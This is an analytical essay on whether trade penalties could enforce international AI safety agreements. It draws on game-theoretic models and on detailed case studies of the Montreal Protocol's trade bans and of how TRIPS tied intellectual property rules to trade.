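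The trade ban must also apply to members that cheat. Otherwise, as Barrett points out, a country could avoid the ban by joining and then ignoring the rule. A member that secretly ignores the rule while the other nine comply gets 13.5 + *R*, which is more than anyone gets honestly. Suppose it loses all its trade, worth 4.5, if caught. With no prize (*R* = 0), inspectors would need at least a 44 percent chance of catching it to make cheating unprofitable. If *R* were 1, they would need a 67 percent chance, and if *R* were 2.5, they would have to catch it every time.

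### How large might the prize be?

Nobody has measured *R*, but several recent models of AI agreements include something like it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances without the other responding. Advancing without a response therefore adds 0.7 to what a country gets from a joint pause, a little under half of the 1.5 that each gains when both pause instead of racing.

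In the ten-country example, each country gains 7 if everyone joins instead of no one. If breaking out added the same proportion as in Gan's illustration, the last outsider would gain about 3.3 by staying out, before any loss of trade. Of this, 2 comes from avoiding the net cost of the rule, and the remaining 1.3 or so is *R*. A complete trade ban would outweigh the total gain from staying out, but a ban that let half the outsider's trade through would not.

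This estimate is fragile because it depends on how much each country values controlling the technology, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of that value. Doubling it in Gan's formulas raises *R* to 5, twice what a complete ban could deter.

The prize is also worth less if the other countries can respond in time. In Gan's model, a country that discovers its rival advancing resumes development too, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. This deters cheating without any trade penalty, but responding in time becomes harder during a long pause because the supply of computing power keeps growing. Gan calculates that a trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start, but less than six months after two years. Inspectors would therefore have to find violations faster as the pause went on.

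*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on chips that could prove how their owners use them, compares the value of winning an AI race with the value of cooperating. It sets cooperation at 1 and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. It takes 1.5 as a reasonable value for winning, but the value could be from 2 to 10 for a government that cares about territory and resources in proportion to their amount. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only for a country with at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough.

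Trade could not easily make up the difference. If winning is worth 2 and a country has a three-in-four chance of it, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 on average. Trade losses would have to exceed 0.35 to deter the country. That is more than a third of the value it places on the whole cooperative outcome, which includes its survival and independence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing country could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant leader to join. Better access to the trailing country's market might be one, though it would have to be generous.

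Trade looks more useful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which examines when a government would pause out of self-interest. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence. In its model, two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, would each prefer a joint pause only if they thought losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Subtracting a trade penalty worth a tenth as much as winning from the payoff for racing lowers that threshold to about 0.8. A modest penalty could therefore change the decision of a government that was already worried, but would have little effect on one that did not believe in the danger.

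In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the prize for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is as large as many people assume. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They argue that a country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals and would struggle to keep one. Rivals could steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centers, and the country could lose control of its own systems. They lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint. These figures only rank the outcomes, so they don't show how large a trade penalty would need to be. But if the ranking is right, a small penalty might be enough.

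Deterrence depends on how large the deciding government thinks *R* is. Leaders who expect AI to determine the balance of power might accept almost any trade loss.

### Countries of different sizes

Real countries differ in how much they depend on trade. Suppose the last outsider is a large economy that makes most things at home and gains only 0.25 from trading with each of the other nine. It would lose 2.25 under a complete ban, barely more than the 2 it saves by staying out, so any prize above 0.25 makes staying out worthwhile. If the members depend on its market, they might lose far more from the ban than it does. By contrast, a small country that sells most of its exports to the United States might join as soon as the United States did, even if hardly anyone else had.

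Counting members would therefore be a poor test of whether a treaty is ready to take effect. A better rule might require members to account for a certain share of world trade or AI computing power, or name the countries that must join. In a study of climate coalitions summarized by Altiorem, an online library on sustainable finance, the United States and Europe were crucial because they import so much, and coalitions were unlikely to last without them. China also mattered, but less. The ranking could differ for AI, where China is a leading developer as well as a market.

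A large country also has to accept the rule itself before it can push others to do so. Irfanoglu (2011), in *Credibility of Trade Sanctions in Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Agreements*, modeled emissions from farming and forestry. In that model, if the United States had joined the rest of the world in cutting emissions, it could use trade sanctions to get China to join too, but only while the carbon price stayed below a threshold. Above that threshold, compliance was too expensive for the penalty to work, as in Nordhaus's simulations.

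Differences between countries can make a trade threat backfire. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different damage from climate change. Depending on how much the groups differed, an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Sometimes the threat was credible only if one group paid the other. Payments might also help with AI safety agreements, particularly for countries that would bear the costs of a safety rule but have little AI industry to protect.

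### Do treaties with penalties work better?

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence for linkage. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

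This finding concerns the treaties' subject matter rather than their enforcement, and trade agreements may succeed for a reason that an AI agreement can't copy. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so if one raises its tariffs, the other can raise its own in return. A country harmed by another's lax AI safety can't retaliate in kind, because relaxing its own rules would endanger everyone, including itself.

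In Hoffman's study, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. That supports giving an AI agreement some form of enforcement. But the study did not test trade penalties separately from other kinds of enforcement, and governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already mean to keep.

### The record of sanctions

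*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and two colleagues, is the best-known count of how often sanctions work. They examined 204 episodes since the First World War and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. About half of those aimed at a modest policy change succeeded, compared with roughly 30 percent of those aimed at regime change. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in.

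Giving up a frontier AI program would be a major change for a country that considers AI vital to its security, but agreeing to license data centers might be a modest one for a country with no such program. A single success rate for sanctions is therefore a poor guide to how either country would respond to a trade threat.

These figures also leave out many threats that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett uses the case to show how a credible threat can work without being carried out. The case would not appear in a list of sanctions that governments imposed.

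Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions and 50 give in at once. The governments then sanction the other 50, and 17 of those eventually yield. The sanctions have a success rate of 34 percent, but 67 of the 100 targets gave in to either the threat or the sanctions. Targets that give in early tend to have the most to lose or the least reason to resist, so governments impose sanctions mainly on the targets that are hardest to persuade.

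The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset helps correct for this by recording threats as well as sanctions. The version published in 2014 contains 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It distinguishes between targets that gave in fully, gave in partly or negotiated a settlement, so the success rate depends on which of these outcomes count as success. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used an earlier version in 2009 and found that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. Earlier research, mostly based on Hufbauer's cases, had found the opposite. Bapat and Morgan's result is encouraging for a coalition, although few of these cases involved a target as powerful as the United States or China.

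TIES can't remove the problem entirely, because governments choose which threats to make. They may avoid threatening countries they expect to resist, which would make threats look more effective than they would be against a determined holdout. The dataset also leaves out countries that join a treaty because its text already bars trade with outsiders, since nobody has to threaten them individually.

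## Did trade restrictions bring countries into the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The most important chemicals it controlled in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so a country could free ride on other countries' cuts.

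Dugoua (2021) reports that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. Countries had reasons to join besides the trade bans, including money, extra time for poorer countries and a growing supply of substitutes.

### What Article 4 banned

The bans are in Article 4 of the treaty. Under the 1987 text in *Article 4*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, that is, by January 1990.

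The rule on exports was weaker. From 1993 it would bar only developing-country members from selling the chemicals to non-parties. Industrialized members could keep selling, but the sales would count against their own consumption limits, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-parties would no longer be subtracted. A country that made 100 tons, imported none and sold 20 to a non-party would then have a consumption of 100 tons instead of 80, which left less of its limit for its own industries. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this rule with a ban on exports to non-parties for every member.

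Article 4 covered products containing the controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, because a ban on the chemicals alone would not have hurt a country that made its own CFCs and exported them in refrigerators. The parties drew up a list of vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and pipe covers, and certain ingredients for plastics. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. The parties never made similar lists for the chemicals that later amendments added. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals would be phased out before the import bans could start.

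The third step would have been much broader, covering products made with CFCs but not containing them, from electronics to flash-frozen food. Members gave themselves until 1994 to decide whether they could ban these too. An expert panel reported in 1993 that inspectors could detect traces of the chemicals in some of these products, but only at great expense. Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs showed no trace. The panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members agreed, finding in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, and asked the panel to keep reviewing the question.

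Members also promised to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to stop subsidizing those exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt.

Under the current text in UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Members kept adding chemicals, and by September 1997 only 72 of the 163 countries that had ratified the original protocol had also ratified the 1992 amendment. The other 91 could not trade with those 72 in some of the newer chemicals unless they qualified for an exemption.

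### The exemption for countries that comply anyway

A non-party can be exempted from the bans if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has reported data to show it. The members applied this rule to Colombia in the early 1990s, according to the list of decisions that accompanies UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. The bans therefore depend on a country's conduct as well as its membership, which may make them easier to defend under WTO rules.

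The exemption was especially relevant to Taiwan, which is not a UN member and could not join the treaty. Taiwan had a large electronics industry and reason to worry about its export markets. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)*, a 2024 case study of Taiwan, describes a phase-out lasting some 30 years. Taiwan could not get money from the treaty's fund, so the trade threat is a plausible explanation for its compliance. Another is that Taiwanese exporters had to satisfy foreign customers who no longer wanted CFCs.

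### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got an extra ten years to meet the limits. In the meantime, industrialized countries could produce up to 15 percent above their own limits to supply them, which was meant to keep the developing countries from building new CFC factories.

At a meeting in London in 1990, members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Industrialized members pay into it according to the scale that sets their UN dues. A committee of seven developing and seven industrialized members decides which projects to support.

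The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Members agreed on another $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99, bringing the decade's total to about $1.3 billion. The OECD reports that some countries quickly acquired more capacity to produce the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation from the fund for closing it.

### Who joined, and when

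Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting, even though the import ban had already begun by then and the treaty had promised them the ten-year delay from the start. India and China said they would join only if they got enough financial help. Once the fund existed, membership grew quickly, reaching 170 by September 1999 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). The 24 countries still outside in 1997 had a combined population of about 120 million, and most were newly formed or at war.

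Ratification dates seem to favor the fund over the trade bans as an explanation, but they cannot separate the two effects because the London meeting agreed to both the fund and the outright export ban. Until then, a country outside the protocol could expect to keep buying CFCs from industrialized countries, even if supplies became tighter.

The OECD thinks the trade bans and the fund mattered for different countries. India and China had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, so the trade bans were not enough to bring them in, but the fund was. Once they joined, the remaining outsiders had few places to buy the chemicals or sell products that used them. The fund thus paid to get membership past something like the tipping point in Barrett's model. But the OECD also says it is impossible to work out how much each factor contributed.

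### South Korea

South Korea is the best single piece of evidence that the trade bans brought countries into the protocol. It was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed, as domestic production rose from 36 percent of consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990. Early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than the money it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, more than ten times what the fund would receive in the whole decade, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, and later agreed not to take money from the fund after its consumption per person had for a time exceeded the limit for developing countries.

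The threatened ban on those exports never took effect. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but the chemicals did not remain in them, so most electronics would have fallen under the third step, which members abandoned the year after South Korea joined. South Korea's government either did not expect the ban to prove impractical or did not want to risk it being enforced. Apparently, a trade threat can work before anyone knows whether it can be carried out.

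South Korea had other reasons to join, including the ten-year delay, help with new technology and signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out. Joining did not bring immediate cuts. South Korea's consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) was about 15 percent higher in 1994 than in 1986. Over the same period, China's nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. The treaty's rules for developing countries allowed all three increases.

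Duncan Brack, who studied the trade provisions for the Royal Institute of International Affairs in 1996, concluded that they had "contributed significantly" to attracting members. The OECD took its account of South Korea's accession largely from his book, so its verdict is not independent of his. O'Connor (1991), in *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, studied how Asian economies were replacing CFCs in electronics. He found that the economies with quotas had cut consumption very effectively, which suggests that exporters could adapt faster than the cost estimates implied.

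### What the statistics can tell us

If the bans worked as in Barrett's model, a country should have been more likely to join once its main trading partners had. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, looked for this pattern in the ratification decisions and found little evidence of it. Most countries seem to have decided without regard to what others did. They also rejected free riding as the reason some countries stayed out.

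This seriously weakens the claim that trade pressure drove membership, but doesn't disprove it. A country's largest trading partners overall may not be the ones that sell it CFCs or buy its refrigerators. Governments could also foresee that the big markets would join, and join before them.

The treaty also became more attractive each year as substitutes improved, so a rush of ratifications could occur even if countries did not influence one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, built a model to separate the effect of rising benefits from the influence of other countries. In it, governments decide in each period whether to join, the net benefit of joining rises over time, and other countries' membership can speed up or delay the decision. Wagner used ratification dates to estimate the direction and size of that influence for the Montreal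 Protocol. But even where countries do speed one another up, trade bans are only one possible cause, because each new member also adds diplomatic pressure and customers for the substitutes.

Evidence from other treaties is more favorable. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015. In its basic model, each additional type of trade restriction in a treaty is associated with about 15 percent more countries joining after the treaty takes effect. The relationship is weaker but still present after accounting for the size of the original members' economies or populations. Treaties with funding, technical assistance or easier terms for developing countries also attracted more members. The trade restrictions may not explain the additional members, however, because negotiators may include them mostly in treaties that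 countries already have reasons to join. The study adds no new evidence on the Montreal Protocol.

### Would they have joined anyway?

The richest countries would probably have joined without trade restrictions. Researchers expected skin cancer rates to quadruple by 2100 if ozone-depleting chemicals were not controlled. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the calculated benefits outweighed the costs for most countries, and that some influential states could justify acting alone. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. A country whose own cuts are worth more to it than they cost does not need a trade threat, and it is not tempted to free ride as countries are in the ten-country example.

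The industry also came to support a treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1986 that with the right incentives it could have substitutes on the market within five years. DeSombre explains that American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Companies developing substitutes also wanted customers abroad. Maxwell (1997) likewise argues that DuPont's self-interest helped shape the rules, as did the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home.

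Those substitutes turned out to be cheaper than almost anyone had expected. In 1987, industries that used CFCs insisted that no economic alternatives existed. The electronics company Texas Instruments later redesigned its production to reduce the cleaning its circuit boards needed, and saved over $300,000 a year. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites several evaluations that found the phase-out faster and less expensive than negotiators had anticipated. But governments that joined in 1990 or 1991 could not have been sure of this. Cheap substitutes therefore probably do more to explain why countries stayed in and accepted tighter limits than why the early members joined.

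The treaty was also partly responsible for the substitutes. Because its trade bans closed off export markets, manufacturers could see that CFCs had a limited future, which made it safer to invest in alternatives. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on refrigerators from non-parties had begun, while Chinese companies that switched to CFC-free models exported more. Foreign buyers were already moving away from CFCs, and the prospect of a ban may have sped up that shift.

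The trade bans probably mattered most to countries like South Korea, which had large exports to protect and a home market too small to replace them. The treaty's founding members had their own reasons to act, and China and India wanted to be paid to join.

### When members broke the rules

The treaty treated members that broke its rules more leniently than countries that never joined. A ten-member committee investigates non-compliance and reports to the full membership, which can recommend aid, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend a country's rights. The drafters feared that something like a trial would make governments defensive and less willing to cooperate.

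Industrialized countries had to stop making most CFCs by the end of 1995. Russia, which had a large CFC industry, missed the deadline, as did Latvia and Lithuania. All three reported this themselves. The other members recommended international aid, and the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, approved nearly $120 million for projects in 11 countries with economies in transition. From July 1996, Russia restricted its exports of the chemicals to developing-country members and former Soviet states.

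In theory, this leniency should have encouraged countries to join and then cheat. But it worked reasonably well with Russia because its government admitted the problem and wanted help closing its factories. It would have been less likely to work with a government that was hiding a violation.

Smugglers exploited the different deadlines. Owners of old air conditioners in rich countries still wanted CFCs, which factories in developing countries could legally make, and recycled CFCs remained legal everywhere. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones or diverted shipments supposedly bound for other countries. Estimates in 1997 put the illegal trade at 20,000 tons a year. *The Economist* reported that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. Members responded by requiring licenses for all imports and exports of the chemicals. They also barred any member still producing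 a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018, when scientists found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have if every country had stopped making it by 2010, as required. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell without China facing a trade ban.

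The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that the members' own reviews of the case found weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. It questions whether those institutions are fit for the next round of chemicals. Smaller breaches also continue. UNEP lists nine developing countries whose 2024 data show they exceeded their limits.

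### The bans still to come

That next round concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce them. The Kigali Amendment extends Article 4 to HFCs by banning trade in them with countries that have not accepted the amendment.

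The Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs took effect in 2019, but its trade bans will not begin until January 1, 2033. More than 160 countries, including China, India and the United States, have ratified the amendment, so they evidently did not need a ban already in force to persuade them. The threat of a ban may still have mattered, because a company building an air-conditioner factory has to think about where it can sell in 2033. Taiwan cannot formally join the amendment but is again following the rules. According to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025), Taiwan's environment ministry issued two sets of HFC regulations in February 2025 in response to the amendment.

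### How AI differs from CFCs

A few producers dominate frontier AI, as they did CFCs and halons, but their governments' positions differ. The United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for almost three-quarters of the 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons in the 20 economies the OECD lists. All three joined the protocol early, so a country outside it stood to lose its best customers from the start. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. A coalition without those two countries would resemble a Montreal Protocol whose first members were small consumers trying to attract the large ones.

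China and India joined the Montreal Protocol once other countries offered to pay for switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Similar funding could persuade a country that objects to AI safety rules mainly because of the cost of regulators or testing. It would be less likely to persuade a government that wants frontier AI for military or economic power, because no fund could easily compensate it for giving that up.

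The greatest difference between ozone-depleting chemicals and AI is perhaps the availability of substitutes. People who bought a refrigerator wanted cold food and did not care which gas was in it. With AI, the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. A model that can find flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them. If an agreement required only testing and good security, a tested model could replace an untested one at moderate cost, and developers that already met the standard might support the agreement as DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol. If it required countries to stop making models more capable, developers would have no equally good substitute to sell.

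Governments also can't hide the evidence of cheating on CFCs, because the gas drifts across borders and scientists in other countries can measure it. Even so, the extra CFC-11 emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone reported them. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable into the air. Inspectors can look for data centers that use a lot of electricity and specialized chips, but they can't tell from either what the chips are computing.

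Finally, customs officers could open a refrigerator and test what was in it. An AI import ban would more often face the same problem as the plan for electronics, since even a chatbot's answers do not reliably show which model wrote them or how its developer trained it. A coalition could avoid this problem by restricting whole categories of goods from a non-party, regardless of how they were made, much as Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids measuring the carbon in each product. Customs officers would then need to know only where the goods came from, but companies that had never used a dangerous model would be penalized too.

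## What did tying intellectual property rules to trade achieve in TRIPS?

Most governments wanted to reduce the danger that the Montreal Protocol dealt with, but many did not want the rules in TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS is therefore a harder test of tying rules to trade. These governments feared that stronger patents and copyrights would make their people pay foreign companies more for medicines, software and films, which local firms had often been copying legally.

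Carlos Correa, who led the commission that gave Argentina's negotiators their instructions, writes in the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) that more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines when the negotiations began in 1986. By 2005, nearly 95 percent of countries had product patent systems, according to *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016).

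### How patents became a trade issue

Until the 1990s the main patent treaty was the Paris Convention of 1883. It required members to give foreign inventors the same treatment as their own, but let each country decide what could be patented and for how long. India granted no patents on medicines themselves and protected the processes for making them for only seven years. Several rich countries had also copied freely while they were catching up. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and Italy had no drug patents until 1978.

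American drug, software and entertainment companies wanted stricter rules backed by penalties. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that ran the Paris Convention, could not punish a country for weak laws, and its developing-country members were trying to loosen the convention further. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a country could retaliate against another that broke the rules, so the companies set out to have copying treated as a trade issue.

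*Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) credits TRIPS to a very small group. In 1986 the heads of a dozen American companies, including Pfizer, IBM and Du Pont, formed the Intellectual Property Committee. Two years later the committee and its European and Japanese counterparts gave GATT's staff a draft agreement. Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India, recalls that the draft was very close to the final text of TRIPS (Watal, 2025, in *WTO TRIPS Agreement*).

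Corporate power does not fully explain this success. Pfizer also led a campaign for rules on foreign investment in the same trade talks, but was disappointed with the results. Sell thinks the patent campaign did better partly because its leaders bypassed the usual industry associations, arrived with a concrete proposal and persuaded American officials that foreign copying was hurting US trade.

### Tariffs on Brazil, pressure on India

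Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unreasonable, even if they break no agreement. Brazil had abolished patents on medicines in 1945 and on the processes for making them in 1969. In 1987 the American drug industry's association asked for an investigation, and in July 1988 President Reagan announced sanctions. The White House promised a list of imports, worth at least $200 million, that the sanctions might target (Reagan Library, 1988).

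The tariffs that followed in October were 100 percent, but they covered only about $40 million of drugs, electronics and paper products (Raghavan, 1988, *Brazil Expected to Move GATT Over U.S. Actions*). Brazil complained to GATT that the tariffs broke its rules. The United States lifted them in 1990, after a new Brazilian government promised a patent law, but opened another investigation in 1993. Brazil enacted the law in May 1996. TRIPS was in force by then, so the tariffs can only partly explain the law.

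In 1988 Congress added a procedure called Special 301. Each year the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, publishes a list of countries with weak intellectual property protection and can investigate the worst. India has been on every list since the first in 1989. In 1992 the United States suspended duty-free treatment for $60 million of Indian goods, and later $80 million. India got a milder listing in 1994 for passing a new copyright act, but it still refused to patent medicines (CSIS's *USTR Postpones Decision on India's IP Environment* (2014)).

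India had good reason to refuse. The World Bank later estimated that TRIPS would cost it a net $903 million a year, more than ten times the value of all the goods that had lost duty-free treatment. Smaller countries gave in more easily. Chile, for example, introduced 15-year patents on medicines in 1991 under pressure from the American drug industry.

The threats also divided the opposition. In 1990 Watal tried to build an alliance among Commonwealth countries to defend compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorize production of a patented invention without the owner's consent. The alliance collapsed after the United States and others pressured Australia and other potential partners. Southeast Asian and Latin American governments also feared angering Washington by siding with India.

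### One package

The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, ran from 1986 to 1994. Its opening declaration mentioned both intellectual property and counterfeit goods, but developing countries insisted for more than two years that they had agreed to discuss only counterfeits. Correa recalls that at a 1988 meeting in Montreal, the developed countries told them there would be no concessions on farm goods or textiles without an agreement on intellectual property.

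The negotiators then combined nearly all the agreements into a single package, which countries had to accept or reject as a whole. A country that disliked TRIPS could in principle have turned down the WTO and kept its rights under the old GATT. But the United States and the European Community withdrew from GATT once the WTO had replaced it, which ended their obligations under it, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

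India exported about $25 billion of goods in 1994. It could have kept trading outside the WTO, but foreign governments would have been free to raise tariffs on those exports, a far bigger risk than losing some duty-free treatment. In the earlier example with ten equal countries, joining is worthwhile only once seven others have joined. With TRIPS, two members were large enough to make staying out unattractive for almost everyone, and they were also the ones that wanted the rules.

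Withdrawing from GATT mattered because it changed what countries would be left with if they rejected the new package. If GATT had survived alongside the WTO, some developing countries might have turned the package down and kept the market access they already had.

### Was it a bargain?

On one account, developing countries accepted TRIPS in return for access to rich countries' markets for clothing and food. Correa, who was in Montreal, thinks coercion describes it better than negotiation between equals. Drahos (2000), in *Developing Countries and International Intellectual Property Standard-Setting*, blames "webs of coercion" created by the United States and the European Union, an argument he developed further with John Braithwaite. Celso Amorim, who negotiated for Brazil, told Intellectual Property Watch in *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities* that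 his side worked "under duress", with threats that included the loss of International Monetary Fund financing.

Sell accepts that TRIPS involved exchange as well as coercion, and adds that developing countries did not fully realize how it would affect them. Their delegations were often badly outmatched. Correa describes junior diplomats in Geneva facing the head of the US Copyright Office or of Japan's patent office.

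Watal's account is less bleak. When the United States tried to restrict compulsory licensing to a few narrow grounds, India proposed putting compulsory licensing and governments' own use of patents under a single set of conditions. Canada, Japan and the European Community supported this, which isolated the United States. India eventually decided that it "could live with" the agreement. This suggests that a weaker country can improve the terms of a package it cannot refuse, provided it has expert negotiators and the stronger countries disagree.

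Rich countries delivered their side of the bargain late and incompletely. They had ten years to abolish their textile quotas and kept many of the most valuable ones until the deadline in January 2005. Their tariffs on clothing stayed relatively high after that, and the United States and Europe soon put new limits on Chinese clothing. Governments also replaced import quotas on farm goods with tariffs, but many set the tariffs so high that little extra trade followed.

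Developing countries had also hoped that WTO rules would end American threats. Picciotto (2002), in *Defending the Public Interest in TRIPS and the WTO*, argued that without TRIPS they would have been even more exposed to such threats. That may be true, but the United States kept using Special 301 after TRIPS. The Star's *United States names Vietnam as top concern country* (2026) reported that on April 30, 2026, the Trade Representative put Vietnam in the worst Special 301 category, the first country placed there in 13 years. A month later, the Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation. Governments considering an AI agreement may reasonably ask whether joining would end the pressure on them.

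### What members had to do

TRIPS requires patents of at least 20 years in practically every field of technology, including medicines. It also covers copyright in software, trademarks, trade secrets and the layouts of computer chips. Members must let owners enforce these rights in court and at the border, and must set criminal penalties for some violations.

Rich countries had until January 1996 to comply, and developing countries had until 2000. Developing countries that did not yet grant product patents in a field such as medicines got another five years for that field. India's deadline for drug patents therefore fell in 2005, on the same day the textile quotas ended. The least-developed countries had until 2006, but WTO members have repeatedly extended that deadline, most recently to 2034.

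Members can enforce TRIPS through the WTO's complaints procedure. A country that loses a patent case and does not comply can therefore face tariffs on exports such as clothing, as the companies had wanted from GATT.

An early case against India shows how trade-backed enforcement could work. While India had no drug patents, it had to accept applications and hold them in a "mailbox" until 2005 so that inventors would keep their place in line. India told its patent office to do this but passed no law requiring it. The United States complained in 1996 and won, and India changed its law in 1999 without anyone having to impose a tariff. The WTO ruling got India to meet a narrow duty it had already accepted, after several years of bilateral pressure had failed to get it to grant drug patents.

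### Laws and practice

The most detailed study of how countries implemented TRIPS, Carolyn Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (2008), found that by the end of 2007 developing countries' laws protected intellectual property more than ever before. But almost half of the 73 countries with a January 2000 deadline had not passed all the necessary laws by then, and several still had large gaps almost eight years later.

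Some of the poorest countries did more than they had to. Almost half of the WTO's 30 founding least-developed members passed TRIPS laws well ahead of their deadline. More than a third of the 106 developing-country members adopted a broad range of rules stricter than TRIPS required, and over half of those that did were least-developed countries. Economists would expect these countries to choose the weakest protection, because they import almost all their technology and have few inventions of their own to sell.

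This is strong evidence that outside influence, rather than national interest, was behind much of the new law. Deere attributes that influence partly to threats and partly to foreign experts, who helped draft the laws and shaped governments' ideas of what a modern patent system should look like. The countries that had been most active in the negotiations, such as India and Brazil, understood the text better and used more of the freedom it left them.

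Officials did not always apply the laws their countries passed. Patent offices in many African countries granted patents on things that national law excluded from patenting. Most developing countries gave themselves the power to issue compulsory licenses, but fewer than 15 had used it by the end of 2007. Trade in counterfeit and pirated goods grew even as the laws against it became stricter.

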